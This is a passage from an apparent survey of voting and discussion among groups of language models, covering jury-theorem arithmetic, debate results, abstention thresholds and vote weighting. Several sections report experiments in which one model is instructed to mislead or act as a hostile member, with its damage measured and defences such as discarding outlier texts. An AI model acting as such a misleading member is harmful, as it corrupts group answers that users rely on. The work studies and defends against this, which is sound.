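| 3 | 0.896 | 0.640 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.512 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.737 | 0.410 |

A misleading member does more harm than an incompetent one. If the third member of the smallest group guessed at random instead, the vote would be right with probability 0.80.

The table shows the worst case, in which the misleading member always knows the right answer and so never votes for it by accident. If it were as fallible as the others and voted against whatever it believed, it would vote for the right answer 20% of the time, and the group of three would reach an accuracy of 0.704. With more than two options, it also has to pick the wrong answer that other members favour. Suppose three of six honest members vote for the right answer, two for one wrong answer and one for another.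 A misleading vote for the more popular wrong answer forces a tie, but a vote for the other leaves the right answer ahead.

The inequality also provides a guarantee. If the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $k$ votes among the honest members, then $k$ misleading members cannot change the result, whatever they vote for. In a large group of independent members, such a lead is almost certain as long as the misleading share $f$ is small enough. With two options, the right answer receives a share of about $(1-f)p$ of all votes, which exceeds one half when

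$$f<1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

The limit on the share of misleading members is 37.5% if honest members are right with probability 0.8, but only 16.7% if they are right with probability 0.6. Below the limit, a larger group is more accurate. If one member in every seven is misleading and honest members are right with probability 0.8, accuracy rises from 0.901 with seven members to 0.984 with 21.

This last step depends on independent errors. In Turkmen and colleagues' hidden-score model, with honest members wrong 20% of the time and a hidden correlation of 0.5, making one member in seven misleading raises the error rate of a very large vote from 11.7% to 16.4%. Adding more members in the same proportion does not lower it. On questions that confuse many honest members at once, the right answer has too small a lead to withstand the misleading votes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness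 of Large Language Models*, found that committees of varied models resisted manipulation much better than a single small model, but noted that the jury theorem alone does not establish such robustness.

### A misleading member that others can read

When members confer, a misleading member can change other members' votes as well as cast its own. Suppose that in the group of seven, each honest member with the right answer has a 0.1 probability of being persuaded to switch to a wrong one, and nobody corrects a mistake. The honest members' accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 0.901 to 0.780. The misleading member's own vote lowers the group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and its persuasion lowers it by about another 12.

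*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied this kind of influence in a mixture of agents with seven models. Three models write responses, three more read those and write their own, and a final model reads the second set and produces the answer without a vote.

The first test was AlpacaEval 2.0, the set of everyday instructions scored by comparison with GPT-4. Llama 3.1 70B, the final model, has a win rate of 38.1% alone, and the honest mixture reached 49.2%. The researchers then instructed one model in the second set of models to argue for the opposite of what the others concluded. The win rate dropped to 37.9%, so a single misleading member eliminated the mixture's entire benefit.

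That member was well placed to do damage because it was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the system, and wrote one of only three texts that the final model read. When a smaller model, Mixtral 8x22B, took the same role, the win rate fell less, from 48.3% to 43.8%. When all three texts were misleading, the win rate was 24.7%.

In the most dramatic result, one misleading member cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3% on a reading-comprehension test of 500 hard four-option questions. The test's design explains much of this drop. The final model could not see the passage, so it had to rely on what the others wrote about it. The honest members started with the correct answer and had to support it without stating it outright. The misleading member started with a wrong answer and argued for it and against the right one. In this version, each member also saw only part of the passage. Without help, the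 final model scored 37.9%.

The losses were smaller when every member except the final model had the full passage. The table shows accuracy in percent with final models of three sizes.

| Final model | No misleading member | One argues for a wrong answer | One also argues against the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 92.4 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 | 96.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0 | 97.6 | 91.8 |

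Even these milder losses are due to the way the system combined its members' work. All the honest members knew the answer, so if they had voted for it, one misleading vote would have made no difference. The size of the losses may be different in systems where the final model can check the source. A larger final model helped on this test but isn't reliable protection, because on AlpacaEval one misleading member did about the same damage whatever the final model's size.

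False arguments could also reach the final model through honest members. When all three models in the first set were misleading, accuracy with Llama 3.1 70B as the final model was 23.2%, even though the three honest models in the next set had both the passage and the correct answer. Accuracy was 64.2% when the misleading models were in the second set instead. They had then read the honest models' texts first, which seems to have weakened their arguments. When the researchers withheld those texts, the misleading models did more harm the closer they were to the final model.

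Wolf and colleagues also tested four defences that do not require knowing which member is misleading. On the reading test, they applied them to the worst case, where accuracy was 44%:

- Sorting the three texts into two groups by meaning and discarding the smaller group raised accuracy to 82%.
- Having the final model answer several times from different subsets of the texts, then discarding the smaller group of similar answers, raised it to 80%.
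- Taking a majority vote over those repeated answers raised it to 61%.
- Showing the final model all three texts and which group each belonged to raised it to 55%.

The first two defences also restored the full win rate on AlpacaEval, but they assume that the odd one out is the misleading member. Sorting three texts into two groups leaves one text alone even when every member is honest, and if two of the three members were misleading in the same way, the filter would probably discard the honest member's text.

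### Hostile members in an open discussion

In many systems, every member reads the others' answers and can revise its own, often over several rounds. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested such a group with four strong members, two weak ones and one hostile one. (In computing, a Byzantine fault is a component that behaves arbitrarily, for example by sending false messages.)

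An earlier method had members trust answers stated with high confidence, and the hostile member claimed to be certain. On 100 competition mathematics problems, where all members could read one another's answers, the strong members' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, while the weak members' rose from 23% to 49%. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong members' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. The hostile member may not have caused these drops alone, since the weak members also gave wrong answers.

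Lee and colleagues then had each member score the others' answers and ignore up to three that it rated below its own. The strong members ended at 78% on mathematics and 82% on the commonsense questions, within 3 points of where they started. This filtering protected them from the hostile member, but they gained nothing from the discussion.

A hostile member can also stop a group from deciding at all, if the system waits for agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of small models to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no number better than any other. Even without a hostile member, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with everyone on a number that one of them had started with. Adding hostile members to a group of eight honest ones lowered the success rate further. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit, and the honest members seldom settled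 on an invalid number. Even when no hostile members were present, telling the agents that there might be some cut the larger of the two models' success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Because there was no right answer, the experiment does not show how easily a hostile member could steer a group towards a wrong one. A vote after a fixed number of rounds would avoid the stalemate.

### Does discussion help honest members?

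Conferring might still be worthwhile if every member is honest, because members could point out each other's mistakes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that this does not happen by default.

In their model, a member's beliefs are like a bag of balls in which each colour stands for an answer. The member answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has heard, including its own. Suppose the bag holds $A$ balls and a share $p$ of them are the right colour. If the member hears $n$ answers from members who are on average as likely to be right as it is, it expects $np$ of them to be right. Its expected share of right-coloured balls after the round is therefore

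$$\frac{pA+np}{A+n}=p.$$

For example, suppose six of the ten balls in a bag are right and five new answers are added. On average, three of the new answers are right, so the share of right answers stays at 0.6, or 9 out of 15. In a single discussion, the share can rise to 0.73 if all five are right or fall to 0.47 if only one is.

The proof assumes that members respond only to how many others hold each view, not to the reasoning behind it. Discussion would raise their accuracy if they could tell good arguments from bad ones, and lower it if they fell for confident mistakes.

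Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even if each member remains as accurate as before, because it makes their answers more alike. If five members answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right with probability 0.683. If they talk until they all agree and each is still right with probability 0.6, the vote is right with probability 0.6.

Choi and colleagues compared voting alone with discussion followed by a vote, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy averaged 72.1%, voting alone 76.9%, and the best of nine versions of discussion 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Longer discussions generally did worse. For Qwen, however, the whole advantage of voting alone came from a set of arithmetic problems, where it scored 99% and the best version of discussion scored 76%.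 On the other six benchmarks, discussion made little difference on average, scoring 73.4% against 73.2% for voting alone.

The results are less favourable to discussion when members differ in ability. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of discussion on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. The group with one Llama and two Mistrals had the largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

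Seven of the ten groups mixed different models, which gives 21 comparisons between a group's vote and its best member's solo accuracy. The vote was more accurate in five of these before discussion, but in only one after discussion, by 1.4 points. These margins are mostly smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but there is no sign in them that conferring helps a mixed group beat its best member.

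Yes-or-no verdicts seem to leave especially little to discuss. In *SLMJury* by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), groups of three small models debated whether a solution to a problem was correct, and no group did better than its strongest member alone. The closest group fell short by 0.7 points, and the best group of different models fell short by 3.3.

### Comparing discussion with revising alone

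Discussion gives members a second chance to think about the question, which might help even if nobody else said anything. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of rethinking from the effect of hearing other members. They had some groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B discuss a problem, while the copies in other groups revised their answers alone. The test used 1,017 mathematics problems with unusually large numbers.

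Discussion raised agreement but did not make the vote more accurate. On average, 83.5% of members ended up with their group's most common answer after discussion, compared with 73.0% when they revised alone, but the vote was right 58.8% of the time after discussion and 61.0% after solitary revision. Groups that read reasoning about unrelated problems did better than either, at 63.2%. Two other small models also gained no accuracy from discussion on these problems, and one of them lost a great deal. For Qwen, discussion used 3.4 times as much text as revising alone.

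*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions from MMLU-Pro. On the questions where the copies disagreed, they changed their answers 37% of the time when simply asked to reconsider. A changed answer after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the discussion caused the change.

To find changes caused by other members, the researchers looked at cases where a member kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to another member's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 cases, the member corrected a mistake in 349, abandoned a right answer in 295, and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 316.

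Members' average accuracy on the disputed questions was slightly higher after reading the others' answers and reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%). But the vote over all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% in both cases, because discussion corrected 107 results that were wrong after solitary revision and reversed 107 that were right.

### Resisting a wrong majority

Discussion can improve on a vote only if it overturns a wrong majority, so some members have to switch to an answer that fewer members hold. Hao and colleagues tested how readily a member does this by choosing which answers it saw from four others.

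| Others with the right answer | Member's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

Members usually ended up right when most of the others were right, but when only one of the others was right, they seldom followed it. This probably explains how the members in the main experiment could become more accurate without improving the vote, because many of the corrections would have come on questions that the majority had already got right.

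Wynn and colleagues found the same pressure on members that started with a correct answer. The fewer other members shared that answer, the more likely they were to give it up. Members changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Telling them they would be rewarded only for correct answers did not fix this, and in many cases it made harmful changes more common. A minority that starts with the correct answer can therefore abandon it before the vote.

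Stronger models resist a mistaken majority better than weaker ones, but they still usually end up wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* by Wu, Li and Li (2025), groups of models solved logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. When most of the group was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so as little as 3.6% of the time. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a group's final accuracy.

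### Where discussion helped

Those logic puzzles are also the clearest case of discussion improving a group's answers. The members debated one character at a time, then voted on each character's role. On puzzles with four characters, the group completely solved 17% before the discussion and 69% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%. Puzzles like these may suit discussion because a member can check a claim against the other statements and show where it fails. When a member followed sound arguments, as judged by another model, it ended up right more than 90% of the time.

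Part of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer, since no comparison with members that revised alone was made to rule this out. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, revising alone and then voting more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt accuracy of 25.6%. A separate supervisor model such as GPT-5 also settled any ties in the puzzle groups.

Other gains from discussion were smaller. Wynn and colleagues' group of three different models improved by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 points on grade-school mathematics after discussion, but it still scored only 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o mini alone. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and had them answer medical questions. A plain vote was 82.4% accurate. Letting every member read all the others' answers raised accuracy to as much as 84.2%, a difference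 of about five questions.

Even on the logic puzzles, the group's vote reflected only part of what the members had learned. After discussing the four-character puzzles, the average member completely solved 77% of them, 8 points more than the group did by voting.

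## Can anyone tell from the votes that the majority is wrong?

A wrong majority can win by the same score as a right one. A 3–2 count shows how many members chose each answer, but not which members they were, how reliable each one is on that kind of question, whether they answered independently or what reasons they gave. Any of these facts could change which answer to believe.

### How a 3–2 vote can support either answer

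Suppose a question has two options, each equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and the members vote independently. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the majority is right are the product of its members' odds divided by the product of the minority's:

$$\frac{P(\text{majority right})}{P(\text{majority wrong})}=\frac{\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{majority}} p_i/(1-p_i)}{\prod_{j\,\in\,\text{minority}} p_j/(1-p_j)}.$$

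If five members each have a competence of 0.7 and split three to two, two of the majority's votes cancel the minority's two. The remaining vote gives odds of 7 to 3 that the majority is right, a probability of 0.70.

Suppose three members with accuracy 0.55 outvote two with accuracy 0.9. The odds that a member is right are about 1.22 at 0.55 and 9 at 0.9. The majority's odds multiply to about 1.83 and the minority's to 81, so the minority is right with probability 81/82.83, or about 0.98.

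The table gives some other possibilities. The count is 3–2 in every row.

| The five members | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All at 0.7, independent | 0.70 |
| All at 0.7, but two of the majority always answer alike | 0.50 |
| All at 0.7, but all three of the majority always answer alike | 0.30 |
| All at 0.3 on this kind of question, independent | 0.30 |
| Majority at 0.55, minority at 0.9, independent | 0.02 |

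The winner's share of the votes also isn't the probability that it is right. When members are independent and equally competent, only the size of the lead matters. If each member is right with probability 0.7, a 51–50 vote is as reliable as a 3–2 vote. A 6–4 vote gives the winner the same 60% share as 3–2, but it is right with probability 0.84. A unanimous vote of five is right with probability 0.99 if the members are independent, and 0.70 if they are copies that always agree.

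### A test of five voting rules

Models can supply more than a vote. They can also state how confident they are, or predict how others will answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether this extra information helps to find the right answer. They used five open-weight models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3-235B, and four sets of questions with two possible answers:

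- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense, which ask whether an everyday scenario makes sense
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE)
- 100 forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended

For each type of prompt, every model answered each question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. Some prompts asked only for an answer, some also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, and others asked what percentage of language models would answer yes. The researchers compared five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the *surprisingly popular* rule, which favours an answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

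The table shows accuracy in percent when all the votes are samples from the same model. Each figure averages the models' published scores, but only four models have results for Com2Sense.

| Rule | BoolQ | Com2Sense | HLE | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 72.0 | 63.7 | 19.7 | 50.7 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 46.4 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| Most confident answer | 71.8 | 48.1 | 15.6 | 52.5 |
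| Weighted by confidence | 73.8 | 46.1 | 15.6 | 50.5 |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 71.9 | 44.2 | 18.8 | 49.1 |
| Surprisingly popular | 74.0 | 49.7 | 19.3 | 50.5 |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. Pooling all five models, which gave 125 votes per question, did not change this.

The four columns are not directly comparable. On the forecasts, single answers were no better than coin tosses, so the models may have had no knowledge for any rule to extract. On HLE, every model scored below 30%, where a coin toss would score 50%. This may be partly because HLE's creators discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which would tend to leave yes-or-no questions with a tempting wrong answer. These scores are also very imprecise because there were only 35 questions.

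The large losses on Com2Sense are hard to explain. Voting lowered the scores of three models by 23 to 24 points each. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 65.0% on single samples but 41.2% by vote. Even if every sample was right on the questions the vote got right, about 40% of samples must have been right on the rest. With samples so evenly split, repeating the vote should often have changed the winner, but changing the randomness setting did so in only 1.5% of cases. Part of the loss may therefore come from how the program read or scored the answers.

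BoolQ is the fairest test of voting because all five models were right more than half the time. Majority voting raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, and made almost no difference to the other three. A test of 100 questions cannot reliably detect gains this small. The experiment therefore supports the claim that confidence and predicted popularity add little to a majority vote more strongly than the claim that voting never helps. It also doesn't directly test questions with many possible answers, where models can make different mistakes.

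The models' stated confidence added little because it tracked agreement nearly as strongly as accuracy. Giving confident answers more weight can therefore strengthen an already popular answer, whether or not it is right. The models were much better at predicting how others would vote than at judging whether their own answers were correct.

Models can agree even when a question has no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter would not explain the agreement. The models must have reacted to particular strings in similar ways.

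### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the surprisingly popular rule in 2017 for human crowds in which most people share a misconception. Each person votes and also predicts how everyone else will vote. With two options, the rule chooses the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer yes and expect 95% of the group to agree with them. The other 20% know the right answer, but realise that most people do not, and predict that 80% will answer yes. The average prediction for yes is

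$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.80=0.92.$$

Only 80% answer "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule chooses "no", the minority answer.

This works only if some voters know the answer and expect to be outvoted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of language models rarely include such a minority. Repeated samples from one model are especially unlikely to include one, since they draw on the same knowledge. On HLE, choosing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time, but on BoolQ the rule was usually right. Without the answers, nobody could tell whether to follow the rule or reverse it. An appendix to the paper describes large gains from the rule on HLE, but the per-model scores do not show them.

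Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, also conclude that the rule suits language models badly, but for a different reason. Their version calculates how many votes to expect for each answer from how the models' answers have coincided on other questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. They prove that, on average, a majority vote gives the right answer at least as large an advantage as this rule does. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people.

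This disagrees with Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found plenty of shared bias but no minority that anticipated it. The proof does not settle the disagreement, because its main version assumes that members err independently and do at least as well as random guessing. These assumptions exclude the shared misconceptions that the rule is meant to overcome.

### The case for relying on the vote

Anyone can check that the winning answer received the most votes, but the count doesn't show whether that answer is correct or why two models outvoted a third. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (Rokon, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Walmart in which three models judge how relevant products are to searches. The researchers chose a majority vote over a trained combination because it gives every model equal weight and needs no extra labelled data to set up. Their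 best ensemble scored 89.96% on 453,000 test examples, 0.7 points above the best single model.

A stronger argument is that answers with more support are often more accurate. *LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) measured this with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The middle column of percentages below is calculated from the other published figures.

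| Test | Vote's accuracy on all questions | Questions on which all four agreed | Accuracy when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% |

On each test, unanimous answers were more accurate than the vote as a whole. On problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition, all the unanimous answers were right. Ning Liu also compared the models' computer programs by running them on the same inputs. Programs passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs behaved alike, and 52.9% of the time when they did not.

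The scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are suspiciously low. In Donghwan Kim's pool of 30 models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the weakest model scored 49% on MMLU-Pro. A problem with the prompts or the grading may have caused some correct unanimous answers to be marked wrong. The mathematics results do not have this problem and are good evidence that agreement among different models can be very reliable.

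Even a perfectly reliable vote share would only show how often an answer is right across a group of questions. Vote shares are *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 60% of the votes are right 60% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of 20 four-option questions on which the votes split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. With exact calibration, the most popular answer is right on 12 of them, the runner-up on four and each of the others on two. The majority is therefore wrong on eight questions, but nobody can tell which eight from the votes, because they split the same way on all 20.

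### How much agreement is enough?

The share of votes for the winning answer measures how concentrated the answers are. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out when that share is enough to show that the answer is right. If no single wrong answer to a given question makes up more than $1/L$ of a model's wrong responses, then any answer the model gives more than $1/L$ of the time must be correct. When wrong responses always divide evenly between at least two answers, $L$ is 2, and an answer that the model gives more than half the time is right. When all the wrong responses can be the same answer, $L$ is 1, and no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

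They estimated $L$ for three small models that read charts, showing each model the same data drawn in eight styles. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to a threshold of 67% to 75%. Half of those questions would need an even higher threshold. Calculating $L$ requires the right answers, so a developer would have to measure it on questions with known answers and hope it carried over to others.

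Training a model to agree with itself can make agreement a worse signal of correctness. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They argue that such training concentrates a model's errors, so agreement rises without the answers becoming more reliable.

Small votes also exaggerate agreement, because chance helps decide which answer wins. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the winner of a five-sample vote receives 69% of the votes on average.

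### Abstaining when support is low

A system can use the vote share to decide whether to answer at all. With *abstention*, it gives no answer if the winner has fewer than a set number of votes. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues measure the effect in two ways:

- *Trust* is the share of given answers that are right.
- *Yield* is the share of questions that receive an answer.

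Raising the threshold only removes answers, so it can't increase the number of right ones. But it can raise trust by removing more wrong answers than right ones. When copies of Llama 3 70B voted on multiplication problems, trust rose from 0.61 to 0.88 as the threshold increased. On longer arithmetic expressions, trust rose from 0.48 to 0.65.

The smaller Llama 3 8B also extracted three facts from each of 500 reports on heart patients. Trust rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for the severity of a leaking mitral valve, and from 0.94 to 0.98 for the heart's pumping capacity, which the model already extracted well. These gains are useful if a person can handle the remaining cases, but all the votes came from copies of one model, and both models are old.

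How well abstention works depends on why a question is difficult. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call a question *bewildering* if it makes a model guess, so that the model's answers scatter, and *deceptive* if it draws the model to one plausible wrong answer. Scattered guesses seldom reach a high vote threshold, but the wrong answer to a deceptive question can.

Suppose five independent members answer questions with two options. Each member is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the rest. A majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If the system answers only when all five agree, it answers 34% of the questions and gets 98.5% of those right.

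If a tenth of the questions are replaced with ones on which every member makes the same mistake, the majority vote is right 75.3% of the time. If the group answers only when all members agree, it skips many of the other questions but none of these, so their share rises from 10% of all questions to 25% of those answered. The answers it gives are then right 74.2% of the time, slightly less often than when it answers every question.

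### Unanimous mistakes

No voting threshold can catch a unanimous mistake, because the wrong answer already has every vote. The co-failure rate β is an upper limit on how often this happens, since members can all be wrong without agreeing. If each of $M$ members that are all wrong independently chooses the same tempting answer with probability $s$, the rate of unanimous mistakes on that answer is

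$$\beta\,s^M.$$

For example, if four members are all wrong on 10% of the questions and $s$ is 0.8, they unanimously give the same wrong answer on about 4%. Ning Liu, who uses a version of this formula, measured this rate at 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared mistakes on GPQA came from a habit the members had in common, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

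Unanimity among samples from a single model is weaker evidence of correctness. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer each of a set of medical questions eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions from MedQA, a collection of exam questions, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

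To find the wrong ones, the researchers measured how far the eight explanations supported one another, because they expected a model with real knowledge to keep giving the same reason. They also searched for evidence against the unanimous answer, showed it to the model and had it answer eight more times. Across three sets of questions, the majority moved away from a wrong answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and from a right one in 3.3% to 5.5%. The evidence seems to have caused the changes, since merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 results on MedQA.

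These checks help, but most wrong answers survived the counter-evidence. Given one right and one wrong unanimous answer from MedQA, the two checks together ranked the right one higher 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the system used the checks to decide when to abstain, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong.

The number of rounds a vote takes can also indicate whether the answer is wrong. When samples disagreed, the same system searched for evidence and generated another round of answers, until all eight samples agreed or eight rounds had passed. On MedQA, answers were wrong 13.4% of the time when agreement was immediate, but 58.2% when the process ended in the fourth round. The final count gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right, because it was unanimous whenever the samples converged.

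### Showing who voted for what

A vote count is more useful when it shows which model cast each vote. Si and colleagues tested this with their four specialists and trained selector, letting the system abstain when the selector's best score was low. On average over the 12 datasets, the system could answer 45.9% of the questions at 80% accuracy with information about the specialists' agreement, but only 26.6% without it. At 90% accuracy, the figures were 34.3% and 12.8%.

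They also tested whether more information helped people judge the system's answers. Twenty people each judged whether 20 answers were right. Ten saw only the question and the final answer. The other ten also saw each specialist's answer, the selector's score for it, and a short description of the specialist's field.

| | Final answer only | With the specialists' answers and scores |
|---|---|---|
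| Correct judgments | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 75.0% | 89.4% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 36.8% | 43.8% |
| Average confidence in correct judgments | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Average confidence in wrong judgments | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Minutes for 20 questions | 15.0 | 13.2 |

The extra information made people faster and more accurate, but it mainly helped them accept right answers. They still accepted more than half of the wrong ones, and they became more confident in both their mistakes and their correct judgments. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had only ten people. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the specialists' answers from that of the scores.

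A person can have the relevant information and still side with a wrong majority. In one example, three specialists gave the same wrong answer to a question about which of two documentaries was filmed first. The multihop specialist, whose field this was, gave the right one. The participant did not recognise the question as multihop and trusted the majority, partly because "all others answer the same". In another case, a participant used background knowledge, which none of the votes supplied, to correctly reject an answer about when people discovered that the sun is the centre of the solar system.

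### Measuring each member's influence

*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) calculates how much each member contributed to a result, using measures from game theory, including the *Banzhaf value*. For a question with a known answer, a group scores 1 if the right answer wins its vote, one half if the right answer ties for first place with one other, and 0 if it loses. A member's Banzhaf value is the average change in this score when the member joins, taken over every possible group of the other members.

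With two options, if $n_+$ of the $n$ members are right and $n_-$ are wrong, the values are

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\left[\binom{n}{n_-}+1\right]\ \text{for a right member},\qquad -\frac{1}{2^n}\left[\binom{n}{n_+}-1\right]\ \text{for a wrong one}.$$

In a 3–2 vote, each right member gets a value of 11/32 and each wrong member gets −9/32, whether the majority or the minority is right. Sarpe and colleagues average these values over labelled examples to find which members usually help an ensemble. They tested the method on conventional classifiers and on different prompts for an image model, but not on language models answering questions.

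The votes on a new question show which members decided the result. In a 3–2 vote, the other answer would have won if any one of the three majority members had switched sides. But nobody can tell whether those three helped or harmed the group without knowing the right answer, which the vote was supposed to find.

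## Can weighting or choosing the voters repair the vote?

A developer who knows how reliable each member is can give the better ones more weight, or leave the weaker ones out. If members err independently, a short formula gives the best weights. Real models violate its assumptions, and researchers have proposed several ways to adapt it, some of which work without knowing the right answers. Most of these methods beat a plain majority vote, but beating the best member is much harder.

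### The best weights for independent members

On a question with two equally likely options, multiplying the odds of the members on each side shows which answer is more likely to be right, as in the 3–2 votes described earlier. Logarithms turn these products into sums. The option more likely to be right is therefore the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where a member with competence $p$ has the weight

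$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982. No other way of combining independent votes is right more often. A member that guesses at random gets a weight of 0. A member that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it chose.

Members with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker members have a combined weight of about 0.8, so the strong member decides every question alone. Accuracy is 0.9, compared with 0.792 for a majority vote. In a group of three, weighting either lets one member outweigh the other two and decide alone, or gives the same result as a majority vote because any two members outweigh the third.

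In larger groups, a weighted vote can beat both the simple majority and the best member. Suppose two members have an accuracy of 0.9 and three have an accuracy of 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. With log-odds weights, the two strong members decide the vote when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they disagree. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927).

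For $K$ options, Ai and colleagues derive the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p},$$

assuming that each member spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Agreement between weaker members is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. With ten options, the weights are 4.39 for a member at 0.9 and 2.60 for a member at 0.6, so two weaker members that agree outweigh the strong one. They also prove that this weighted vote is more accurate than every member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

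### Where the formula fails

The formula treats every vote as separate evidence, so members that share errors get too much weight. Suppose three members with an accuracy of 0.75 always give the same answer, and a fourth has an accuracy of 0.9. The three have a combined weight of 3.30 against the fourth's 2.20, so they win every vote, and the group's accuracy is 0.75. Their shared answer should have the weight of only one vote, 1.10.

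A single weight per member also can't account for a model being better at some kinds of question than others. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, OLMo-2-1B answered only 41.0% of all questions correctly but was the best of the nine small models at grade-school mathematics. Giving each model a separate weight for each type of question still raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, partly because just 120 of the 1,560 questions were mathematical.

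Finally, someone has to estimate each member's accuracy, normally by testing it on questions with known answers. Small errors in this estimate can change the weights considerably. On 100 labelled questions, a member with a true accuracy of 0.9 can easily score 0.87 or 0.93, which would give it a weight of 1.90 or 2.59.

### Fitting weights to labelled problems

Komiyama and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by working from each model's measured answers to each problem. Their method finds weights for a very large vote in four steps:

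1. Collect at least 80 answers to every problem from every model, and estimate how often each model gives each answer.
2. For each problem, write down the condition that the right answer has a larger weighted average share than every wrong one. These conditions are linear inequalities in the weights.
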